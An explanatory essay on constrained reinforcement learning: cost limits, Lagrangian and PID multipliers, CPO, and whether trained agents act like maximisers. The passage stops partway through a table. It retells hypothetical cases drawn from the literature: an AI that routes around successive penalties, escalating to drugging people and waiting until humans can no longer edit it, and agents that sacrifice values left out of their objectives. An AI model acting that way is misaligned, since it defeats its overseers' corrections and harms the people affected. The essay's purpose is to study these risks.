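# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained under a cost limit behave like constrained maximisers?

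## Cost limits, trained agents and the argument about maximisers

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate count of unsafe events, called the cost, under a limit. For example, a simulated robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat floor has to reach a marked goal. Each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere new. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones. The robot can drive through them, but each time step it spends inside one adds 1 to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer permits an average cost of up to 25 per episode.

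Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced this robot in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as part of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that they built at the AI company OpenAI. A more recent suite, Safety-Gymnasium, adopted the task and describes it on its documentation page *Goal*. At each step the robot receives a reward of (D_last − D_now)β, which is how much closer it has moved to the goal multiplied by a constant β. It also receives a bonus when it reaches the goal. The easier of the two versions with hazards has eight hazard zones and one vase, which represents a fragile object. The robot's sensors detect where the vase is, but hitting it incurs no cost in this version.

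Training changes the robot's policy, the rule that maps its observations to the probabilities of its actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs turning and driving commands. The return is the agent's total reward in an episode, usually averaged over episodes. The cost is a separate signal that counts unsafe events, here 1 for each step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The cost limit, written d, is the highest average cost per episode that the designer permits.

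Together these pieces make up a constrained Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a limit. The problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and the sums run over one episode. E is the average over all sources of randomness, including the floor layout, which changes with every episode, and the policy's random choice of actions. With d = 25 and 1,000 steps, the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazard zones. The limit applies to the average, so single episodes may go over it.

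Some versions are stricter, such as a separate limit for every state or a limit on the probability of a costly episode. The limit on expected cost is still the most widely adopted, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). *CRAX* is a newer benchmark, and its experiments also set d at 25.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, because nobody can work out the right size of penalty from the safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit lets the designer state the requirement directly. Critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and the agent is free to do any harm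 that the function omits. Ray and colleagues reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from human data what to penalise. They also conjecture that a list of things to avoid will carry over from one task to another better than a reward function does.

The criticism has an older and more general form, which concerns an idealised agent and says nothing in particular about neural networks.

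### Edge instantiation

A maximiser is an idealised agent that compares all available options and takes the one with the highest score, an operation mathematicians call the argmax. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an agent will tend to satisfy a stated goal in a way its designers find bizarre. In *Edge instantiation* (2016), he hypothesised that for most goals people might try to formalise or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions.

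His main example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training material. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful maximiser with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score rises with the number of faces and matter is limited, so the maximiser would make each face as small as possible, even though the goal doesn't mention size. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to set the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

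This is a stronger claim than that instructions are ambiguous. A maximiser systematically picks extreme cases from the things that count as smiles. If ambiguity were the only problem, we would expect a more or less random pick, which would often be an ordinary smile.

Patching the goal does not obviously help. In a second example, an agent has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays within the limit and builds other machines that do the flooding. Suppose the designers instead give it a goal it can satisfy completely, scoring 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for less. The agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by filling the cauldron again and again, so the extreme plan has a higher expected score.

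Yudkowsky writes that the problem is much less severe for agents that are not advanced, because they have fewer strategies to choose from, and he warns that patches that work on weak agents will not work on strong ones. A robot with two controls and eight circles to avoid has few bizarre strategies available. If it behaves sensibly, that does not count against the hypothesis about advanced agents, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute with experiments of this kind.

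### The nearest unblocked strategy

The cauldron example, in which a similar plan replaces a forbidden one, follows a pattern that the wiki Arbital calls *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If designers add a penalty for one bad behaviour and it rules out the best-scoring plan X, the next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

The page illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI files documents and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers attach a 100-point penalty to doing that. It then plans to give them cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the AI considers developing a new drug that is not on the list. They extend the penalty to any psychoactive drug that the AI forcibly administers. It considers building a separate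 machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it. After the programmers block both, it considers an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

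On round i, the system has preferences U_i, and its best reachable option is X_i, which the humans dislike. They patch this by adding a penalty term P_i, which gives new preferences U_{i+1}, and for a while the best option looks acceptable. Then the set of options grows, and the new optimum X_{i+1} is very similar to X_i, with the smallest change that escapes P_i. The problem returns only when a patch is followed by an increase in what the system can do, so a patch alone may appear to work.

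Blocking the options the agent ranked highest has moved their closest remaining alternative to the top, which requires no ill will. According to an earlier wording in the page's revision history on LessWrong, the agent has no hidden preference for the bad feature.

Arbital lists three preconditions, and the argument is only as good as they are in a given case.

- The agent is a consequentialist, which means that it selects actions by their consequences, or it runs some other search in which a block at X can lead to a similar X′ that meets the same criterion.
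- The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the strategies close to X. In noughts and crosses a designer can forbid the centre square and check every other square for one that works almost like it. Nobody can check every substance or trick that works almost like heroin.
- The designers have no complete specification of what they value in the domain. A chess program needs no endless series of patches, because the rules say exactly which final positions are wins.

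According to a remark attached to the chess example, a maximiser need not be excellent to behave like this. A very early chess program that tried to pursue good consequences, but did so badly, might keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If that were forbidden, it might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons.

The robot meets the second and third preconditions only on a small scale. Its floor layouts vary endlessly, but the floor holds very few kinds of object. The designers placed the vase there themselves, so they know which harm they left out of the cost function. This makes testing easier, because an experimenter knows where to look. It is much less clear whether the robot meets the first precondition.

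The discussion under the Arbital page was about the same precondition. One commenter doubted that anybody would build a system that maximises something and excludes bad solutions with an improvised penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". The page's author suspected that the real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would be consequentialists, or would take the maximum of anything over a rich space. He thought they would, and promised to state the condition more openly in the article. Constrained reinforcement learning has much the same form as the design the commenter dismissed, since its objective is the highest return among policies whose cost stays within a limit. But the form of the training problem does not determine what sort of agent training produces.

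### Three meanings of "at the edge"

Observers sometimes say that constrained agents "live at the edge" of what their limits allow. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a trained robot may show any one without the others.

It can mean that the average cost equals the limit, J_C(π) = d. Under a limit of 25, a policy with an average cost of 5 counts as no better than one with 25, so if extra steps in hazard zones bring the robot to its goals faster, the best permitted policy takes them until its average cost reaches the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ideal solutions, but adds that policies trained by standard methods often stop short of the limit. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, one widely used training method kept costs close to whatever limit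 the experimenters chose.

It can also mean movement close to a hazard, with the robot passing just outside the edge of a zone. The average cost does not show how close the robot's route comes to the zones. A robot can reach an average cost of 25 by cutting through the middle of one zone and keeping well away from the rest. Another can have a cost of zero and still pass very close to every zone, because the cost function registers only whether the robot is inside one.

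It can also mean behaviour in an unpenalised region, that is, harmful or unwanted behaviour that adds nothing to the measured cost. For example, the robot could knock over the vase repeatedly with a cost of zero.

The argument about maximisers applies to all three, but much more strongly to some than to others. An ideal maximiser would have an average cost equal to the limit whenever unsafe steps increase return, but so would many systems that are nothing like a maximiser. A common training procedure multiplies the cost by a weight, raising the weight when cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below. This pulls the average towards the limit of 25 in roughly the way a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. An average cost near the limit therefore doesn't show that an agent is comparing all available options.

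The argument implies that a robot will move close to a hazard only under certain conditions. Clearance, the distance the robot keeps from a hazard zone, is an unconstrained variable in Russell's sense. A wide detour takes time, so a maximiser would reduce its clearance to nothing wherever the short route to the goal runs past a zone. If the zone is out of the way, the argument gives no reason to expect the robot near it. If the robot steers imprecisely, even a perfect maximiser might keep a margin, because following the edge would sometimes put it inside the zone. Passing near a zone does no harm if the designer has drawn it correctly, but if the real danger extends beyond the circle, the strip just outside is dangerous and carries no penalty.

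The remaining case is the unpenalised region, which is what the original texts are about. The heroin story is a series of harms that each escape the latest penalty. A maximiser whose score does not include the vase is indifferent to it, so it will hit the vase when the vase stands on the fastest route and drive round it when a collision would slow it down. The idea of the nearest unblocked strategy also predicts that when a penalty closes the route through the hazards, the robot should hit the vase more often, provided that going through the vase is the next-fastest route. A robot that hits the vase equally often with and without a cost limit may just be clumsy. Stronger evidence of maximising would be a rise in the unpenalised harm when the designer penalises a related one, in situations where the unpenalised harm increases the robot's score.

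### Training-time optimisation and run-time search

Even that comparison leaves open where the maximising happens. There are two candidates, the training process and the trained network.

Training-time optimisation adjusts a network's weights so that the network scores better on the training objective. It is a limited search over policies, because it moves in small steps from the current policy and never compares all possible policies. In run-time search, the trained agent itself compares possible plans while it acts. A network that did this would predict where several routes lead, score them and take the best.

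Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using the example of a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it does not search for ways to do so. Its designer did that search earlier. They argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs internally, so good results do not show that it is one. A neural network can contain such a search, and they cite TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search over future states into the network. Most networks have no such component by design, so it is an open question whether training has produced something equivalent.

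Two robots could therefore drive identically on every training floor but choose their routes differently. One has a set of reflexes, such as turning left when the hazard reading on the right grows strong, while the other plans each route afresh. Hubinger and colleagues note that once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the training objective. If the designer then declares a ninth zone off limits in a way that the reflexes do not cover, the first robot drives as before. The second can find the nearest permitted route, provided that the new rule affects how it scores routes.

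Arbital's first precondition mentions "some other search", so the argument can apply to training even where it fails for the trained network. Suppose that routes across the vase earned more return. Training would strengthen the weights that produced them, and the finished robot would knock the vase over without planning or comparing options. The robot would still be harmful, but the search that led to the harm would have ended with training. A robot that searches at run time could invent a way around a new rule, whereas this one would not until somebody trained it again.

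Suppose a trained robot averages a cost of 24.9, cuts across the edges of the hazard zones and pushes the vase out of its way. Which of these behaviours would be evidence that the argument about maximisers applies to the network itself, and which would be evidence only of how someone trained it?

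## How constrained training brings a policy to its cost limit

We can explain an average cost of 24.9 under a limit of 25 without knowing what the network computes while it drives. A problem with only two choices shows why the best permitted policy has an average cost equal to the limit and how training pushes the average towards it.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes in each episode. The fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 50. The slow route has a return of 4 and a cost of 0. The limit is 25. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of taking the fast route:

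J_R = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

J_C = 50p

The limit requires 50p ≤ 25, so p can be at most 0.5. Return rises with p, so the best permitted policy takes each route half the time, with an average return of 7 and an average cost of 25. Half of the episodes cost 50 and the other half cost nothing, so no single episode costs 25.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Return and cost are linear in p here because the robot chooses only once. In a longer task, they are not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the robot must go straight on at two junctions in a row to complete the fast route. Policy A goes straight on at both. Policy B turns off at the first junction, and would turn off at the second if it got there. A policy that averages their action probabilities goes straight on with probability 0.5 at each junction, so it completes the fast route in a quarter of episodes, rather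 than the half that a linear relationship would give.

Mathematicians avoid this difficulty by describing a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. This description is the policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s,a). Theoretical work usually gives later steps less weight by multiplying step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The definition is then:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

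The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. To find the return, multiply the reward for each state-action pair by how often the policy visits it, and add up:

J_R = Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ)

The formula for J_C has c in place of r. The task fixes r and c in advance, so return and cost are both linear in ρ. If one occupancy measure is halfway between two others, its return and cost are halfway between theirs. For benchmarks that add up cost over a fixed-length episode, expected visit counts can replace discounted ones, as long as the state includes the time step.

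Some tables of frequencies don't correspond to any policy, because a robot can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′, the entries must satisfy

Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. These equations are linear in ρ, and so is the cost limit. Maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities is a linear programme, a type of problem with reliable methods of solution. The optimal policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′).

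The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so any point on the straight line between two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the two-junction example, the policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of A and B goes straight on with probability 0.5 at the first junction and always goes straight on at the second, because only A reaches the second.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues note that linear programming finds the optimal policy when the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known. A robot with continuous sensor readings and unknown physics meets neither condition, so its designers have to train it by trial and error. The linear programme still describes the solution that training is meant to approach.

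### Why the best policy uses up the limit

A constraint is active if it changes the best solution. Fan and colleagues prove that when a cost limit is active, every optimal policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. Their theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is within the limit, and every policy with the highest unconstrained return exceeds it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that π* is the best permitted policy and that its cost is below d. Let π_u be a policy with the highest return when there is no limit, so that its cost is above d. The return of π_u must be strictly higher than that of π*. If they were equal, π* would itself be an unconstrained optimum within the limit, which the assumptions rule out. Now mix the two occupancy measures, with weight w on π_u:

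J_R(mix) = (1 − w) J_R(π*) + w J_R(π_u)

J_C(mix) = (1 − w) J_C(π*) + w J_C(π_u)

For any w above zero, the mix has a higher return than π*. Its cost stays within the limit as long as w is at most (d − J_C(π*)) / (J_C(π_u) − J_C(π*)), which is positive. So some permitted policy has a higher return than π*, which contradicts the claim that π* was the best one.

In the two-route example, a policy with p = 0.2 has a cost of 10 and a return of 5.2. The formula allows a weight of up to (25 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.375 on the fast route. With that weight, the cost rises to 25 and the return to 7.

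The proof doesn't depend on how a policy selects its actions, so an optimal policy has a cost equal to the limit whether it plans each route or reacts without planning.

### When the limit goes unused

If the designer raises the limit to 60, the robot can take the fast route in every episode. The best policy has p = 1 and a cost of 50, which leaves 10 units unused. The constraint is slack, meaning that removing it would not change the best policy.

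An optimal policy can also stay below the cost limit when two routes tie. Suppose somebody clears a third route with a return of 10 and a cost of 0, and the limit is 25 again. The robot now gets the same return from the third route as from the costly one, so any mix of the two with an average cost between 0 and 25 is optimal.

The result also fails when policies cannot mix. If the robot had to take the same route every time, its best option under a limit of 25 would be the slow route, with a return of 4 and a cost of 0. Its cost would stay far below the limit, even though a higher cost would bring more return, because it couldn't take the fast route only half the time. This matters less when the floor layout changes with every episode, because a robot that never acts at random can still take the fast route on half of the layouts, for an average cost of 25.

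### The multiplier as a price on cost

Most constrained training replaces the limit with a price. It combines return and cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the amount subtracted from a policy's score for each unit of cost. For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the highest score, J_R − λJ_C. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. The scores in the two-route example are as follows.

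| λ | Fast route, 10 − 50λ | Slow route | Best choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | fast | 50 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 4 | fast | 50 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 4 | any mix | 0 to 50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4 | slow | 0 |

Solving a second optimisation problem, the dual problem, gives the right λ. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best permitted return, because a policy within the limit has nothing subtracted from its return and may have something added. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this highest value. With a limit of 25, the Lagrangian is 10 − 25λ for the fast route and 4 + 25λ for the slow one. The larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at λ* = 0.12, where both are 7. The best permitted policy also has a return of 7, so the duality gap, which is the difference between this minimum and the best permitted return, is zero.

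The value 0.12 is also how much return one more unit of permitted cost would add, so a limit of 26 would allow a return of 7.12. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes this as the slope of the frontier, the curve of the highest achievable return for each level of cost. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit slightly reduces the return a lot. λ* also depends on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, λ* would be 1.2, although the limit and the best policy would be the same. This is one reason a designer who knows the safety requirement still can't work out the right penalty in advance.

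With a limit of 60, the Lagrangian is 10 + 10λ for the fast route and 4 + 60λ for the slow one. Both rise with λ, so the lowest maximum is at λ* = 0. The general rule is complementary slackness:

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Either the price is zero or the cost equals the limit. Both can be true at once.

### Zero duality gap and neural networks

The duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning generally, as well as in the simple two-route problem, provided that policies can be any probability distributions over actions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

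Their proof uses the best achievable return as a function of the limit d. In the two-route example, this is 4 + 0.12d up to d = 50 and 10 from there on. The function is concave, which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero. Concavity holds in general because policies can be mixed through their occupancy measures, as in the boundary proof. If the robot is not allowed to mix policies, the function is a step that jumps from 4 to 10 at d = 50. At d = 25, the dual problem still gives 7, but the best permitted policy has a return of 4, so the gap is 3.

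A neural network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore consider networks that can copy any policy to within ε, meaning that in every state the differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most ε. The optimum found through the dual problem is then lower than the true one by no more than

(B_0 + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B_0 and B are bounds on the reward and cost at a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the division by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, so the guarantee is useful only if the network can copy policies very closely.

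Their convergence result also assumes that, for every value of the multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a network whose score is within a fixed distance of the best possible score. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach its goal. The shorter path led over the unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each multiplier, and shrank more slowly when they used a single step of trial-and-error learning instead. The agent learned to take the safe bridge either way, but policies that grouped many squares together had larger gaps, and the coarsest could not learn the task at all.

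Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks used in practice do not satisfy their assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If a robot can pass a hazard on the left or on the right, for example, a bell curve centred between the two steers it into the hazard. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, warn that such policies may settle on a single, inferior option, so they use a more flexible kind of network.

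The boundary result has a similar restriction. Fan and colleagues show that it carries over if the networks can achieve the true constrained optimum, in which case every best network meets the limit exactly. Without that condition, they claim only that a network below the limit can turn some of its unused cost into return if a small change to its weights raises both cost and return. A network with no such change available may stay below the limit.

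The duality gap can become positive for other reasons too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to cope with the worst of them, and returns to zero when the uncertainty is removed. For teams of agents that choose their actions separately, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) point out in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* that even the best Lagrange multiplier may lead to a policy that misses the constrained optimum.

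### Fixed and adaptive multipliers

A designer could fix λ before training, but in the two-route example no fixed value makes the even mix the only best policy. At the correct value, 0.12, every mix of the routes scores 4, so the training objective doesn't favour an average cost of 25 over one of 0 or 50. At 0.119 the best policy always takes the fast route, and at 0.121 it never does.

The same problem arises beyond the two-route example. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. Networks can add a further difficulty if the combinations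 of cost and return they can achieve form a shape with a dent in it, because a weighted sum never selects a point inside the dent. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) explains that weighted sums recover the whole boundary when the shape is convex, and mentions constrained reinforcement learning as a field where it may not be.

An adaptive multiplier changes during training according to the measured cost:

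λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ reacts. The multiplier stops changing only if the cost equals the limit, or if λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. So if training settles with a positive multiplier, the cost equals the limit. With a limit of 60 in the two-route example, even if the policy always takes the fast route, the multiplier falls by 10η at each update until it reaches zero and stays there.

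A policy can settle at the cost limit without being a good one. Suppose there were a hidden shortcut with a return of 9 and a cost of 0, which the robot never found in training. The best policy would mix the shortcut with the fast route, for an average return of 9.5 at an average cost of 25. A robot that knew only the original two routes could also settle at an average cost of 25, but with an average return of 7. An observer who saw only the cost couldn't tell this robot from one following the best policy.

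λ also cannot be negative, so the multiplier can discourage cost but never reward it. When a robot is below the limit and λ = 0, its cost rises only if the extra cost brings return or if its behaviour drifts by chance. In Fan and colleagues' own method, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, part of each update pushes cost down when it is above the limit and up when it is below, even if the extra cost brings no extra return. A cost at the limit would then be even weaker evidence about the policy.

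Suppose the adaptive rule starts with λ at 0 and η at 0.001, and that after each update the robot switches completely to the better route. The robot takes the fast route for the first five rounds, and λ rises by 0.025 each time, to 0.125. The slow route is now better, so the robot takes it, and λ falls to 0.1. This makes the fast route better again, and the robot alternates between the two routes from then on. Over many rounds the average cost approaches 25, but the policy in each round has a cost of either 50 or 0.

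Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the multiplier keeps adapting while the agent acts, the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible return. This guarantee does not cover the policy that exists when training stops. They therefore give the network the current multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after training. A standard constrained robot receives neither the multiplier nor the limit as an input, so whatever keeps its cost near 25 after training has to be in its weights.

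Real training changes the weights in small steps, which makes a stable mix possible. Proofs that it converges usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust to each new value. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A very large multiplier can also make learning unstable. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, where they reversed the usual setup and minimised cost subject to a minimum return. Their multiplier could grow very large early in training, before the agent had learned the task, so they rescaled the objective to keep its overall size bounded. Stooke and colleagues do much the same by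 dividing J_R − λJ_C by 1 + λ.

### Oscillation and the PID multiplier

Small steps do not remove the swings by themselves. Suppose training changes p in proportion to the slope of the Lagrangian, 6 − 50λ, and changes the multiplier λ in proportion to 50p − 25. If the cost is above 25, the multiplier rises until the cost has fallen back to 25. By then λ is above 0.12, so p keeps falling and the cost drops below the limit. The multiplier then falls, but p starts to rise again only when λ is below 0.12, and the cost later rises past the limit again. The same equations describe a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, so the swings never die down as long as p stays between 0 and 1.

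Stooke and colleagues observed the same pattern with simulated robots. Cost and multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, and in most Safety Gym environments the cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and was slow to settle. Control engineers would recognise the standard update as integral control, which reacts to the accumulated sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues added two more terms and obtained a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

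λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is J_C − d, the current excess over the limit. I is the running sum of these excesses, set to zero whenever it would become negative. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The three constants K set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to the usual adaptive multiplier.

The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. This shrinks the swings, as friction would in the spring comparison. But the term is zero when the cost equals the limit, where the two-route example needs a multiplier of 0.12. With the proportional term alone and K_P = 0.01, the multiplier would reach 0.12 only when the cost exceeded the limit by 12, so the cost would settle at 37. The integral term can hold the multiplier at 0.12 when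 the cost is at the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

In a button task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at each of four limits between 50 and 200. A larger integral constant also reduced them, but very high settings made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the return. In another run, the derivative term removed the overshoot and made the cost rise more slowly towards the limit. The multiplier can also change too slowly. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, it did not rise fast enough to meet a tight limit. With a step size ten times larger, the agent met the limit but earned a lower reward.

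Li and colleagues use an older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term to the penalty. They apply it to the estimated cost of individual actions. If we apply it instead to the average cost in the two-route example, the mixes no longer all score the same at λ = 0.12, because the quadratic term lowers the score of every mix whose average cost is not 25. The even mix becomes the only best policy, and the swings around it die down.

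### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update, Achiam and colleagues look for a new policy π close to the current policy π_k by solving a small constrained problem:

maximise E[A_R(s,a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A_R(s,a) is how much more return an action brings than the current policy would get on average from the same state, and A_C is the same for cost. The advantages are averaged over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would choose. The left-hand side of the cost condition is an estimate of the new policy's cost. D measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and δ limits this distance because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

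Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. CPO approximates return and cost with linear functions of the network's weights, and the distance with a quadratic one. According to the appendix to *CSPO* (2026), the simplified problem has its own multipliers, one for the cost limit and one for the distance. CPO recomputes both at every update.

Suppose a CPO update can change p by at most 0.1 in the two-route example, and training starts at p = 0.25, with a cost of 12.5. The first two updates raise p to 0.35 and then to 0.45. The cost is then 22.5, so the limit has not restricted either update and the multiplier is zero. A third full step would bring the cost to 27.5, so the limit stops the update at p = 0.5, and its multiplier is 6/50 = 0.12. This is the same multiplier as in the dual problem, but CPO does not build it up from past violations. In this noiseless example,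 the cost never exceeds 25.

In real training the estimates contain errors. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, it permits an excess of about 140, although a robot that incurred a cost of 1 at every step would have a total discounted cost of only 100. Bohez and colleagues add that methods of this kind assume a starting policy that already respects the limit, which an untrained robot may not have.

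## The case that the argument carries over to trained networks

Supporters of carrying the argument over can accept that the trained network only reacts to its sensors and does not compare plans, because they hold that the search already happened during training. They also hold that training on an incomplete objective sacrifices what the objective leaves out whenever this raises the score, even if training maximises the objective poorly. Much of the work behind these claims concerns objectives in general rather than cost limits.

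### Training as the search

Arbital's argument applies to any search that can move to a similar solution when one is blocked, and training is such a search. If a robot has learned to cut through hazard zones and the designer adds a penalty for entering them, further training adjusts the network's weights so that the robot takes those routes less often and the best-scoring remaining routes more often. Those remaining routes may run across a vase.

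Yudkowsky makes a related point about an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, instead of looking for the best one. If the task is to fill a cauldron, flooding the workplace passes this test, and so does adding four buckets of water and stopping. But if the part of the agent that suggests plans is optimised to save disk space, it may happen to suggest the flood, and the rest of the agent will accept it. One stage that optimises hard is enough for this to happen. Yudkowsky was describing stages of an agent's own thinking, but the same reasoning applies if the optimising stage is the training process and the network it produces optimises nothing.

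Arbital also gives a human parallel. When a law bans a profitable practice, people often switch to a similar one that barely complies, although few of them could have compared every option.

This part of the case has two weak points. First, trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that the robot has tried, so a robot that never stumbles on a harmful shortcut in training will not learn it. An ideal maximiser would use the shortcut as soon as it became the best option. Second, the search ends when training stops. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then run the system with fixed weights. Such a system is not explicitly optimising an objective while it acts, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work. So this view predicts only what a robot does on floors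 like its training floors, and what it does after more training.

### What an incomplete objective gives up

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he made it, with results he did not want.

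Russell's statement doesn't explain why a variable that isn't in the objective should change at all. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold if the system pushes some of the k variables to values that would not normally occur, but it may fail if they only have to reach plausible values. A constrained robot has a target of each kind. Its cost only has to average 25 or less, but training always favours a higher return.

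Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply a mechanism, which is competition for a shared resource. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s_1, …, s_L), and a human wants more of each. The human's utility U(s) therefore rises with every attribute. The resource limits which states are possible:

C(s) ≤ 0

C also rises with every attribute, so once the resource is used up, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value b_i. The human gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, and its proxy score approaches the highest possible value.

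Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table below assumes the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being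 at 7 each.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility |
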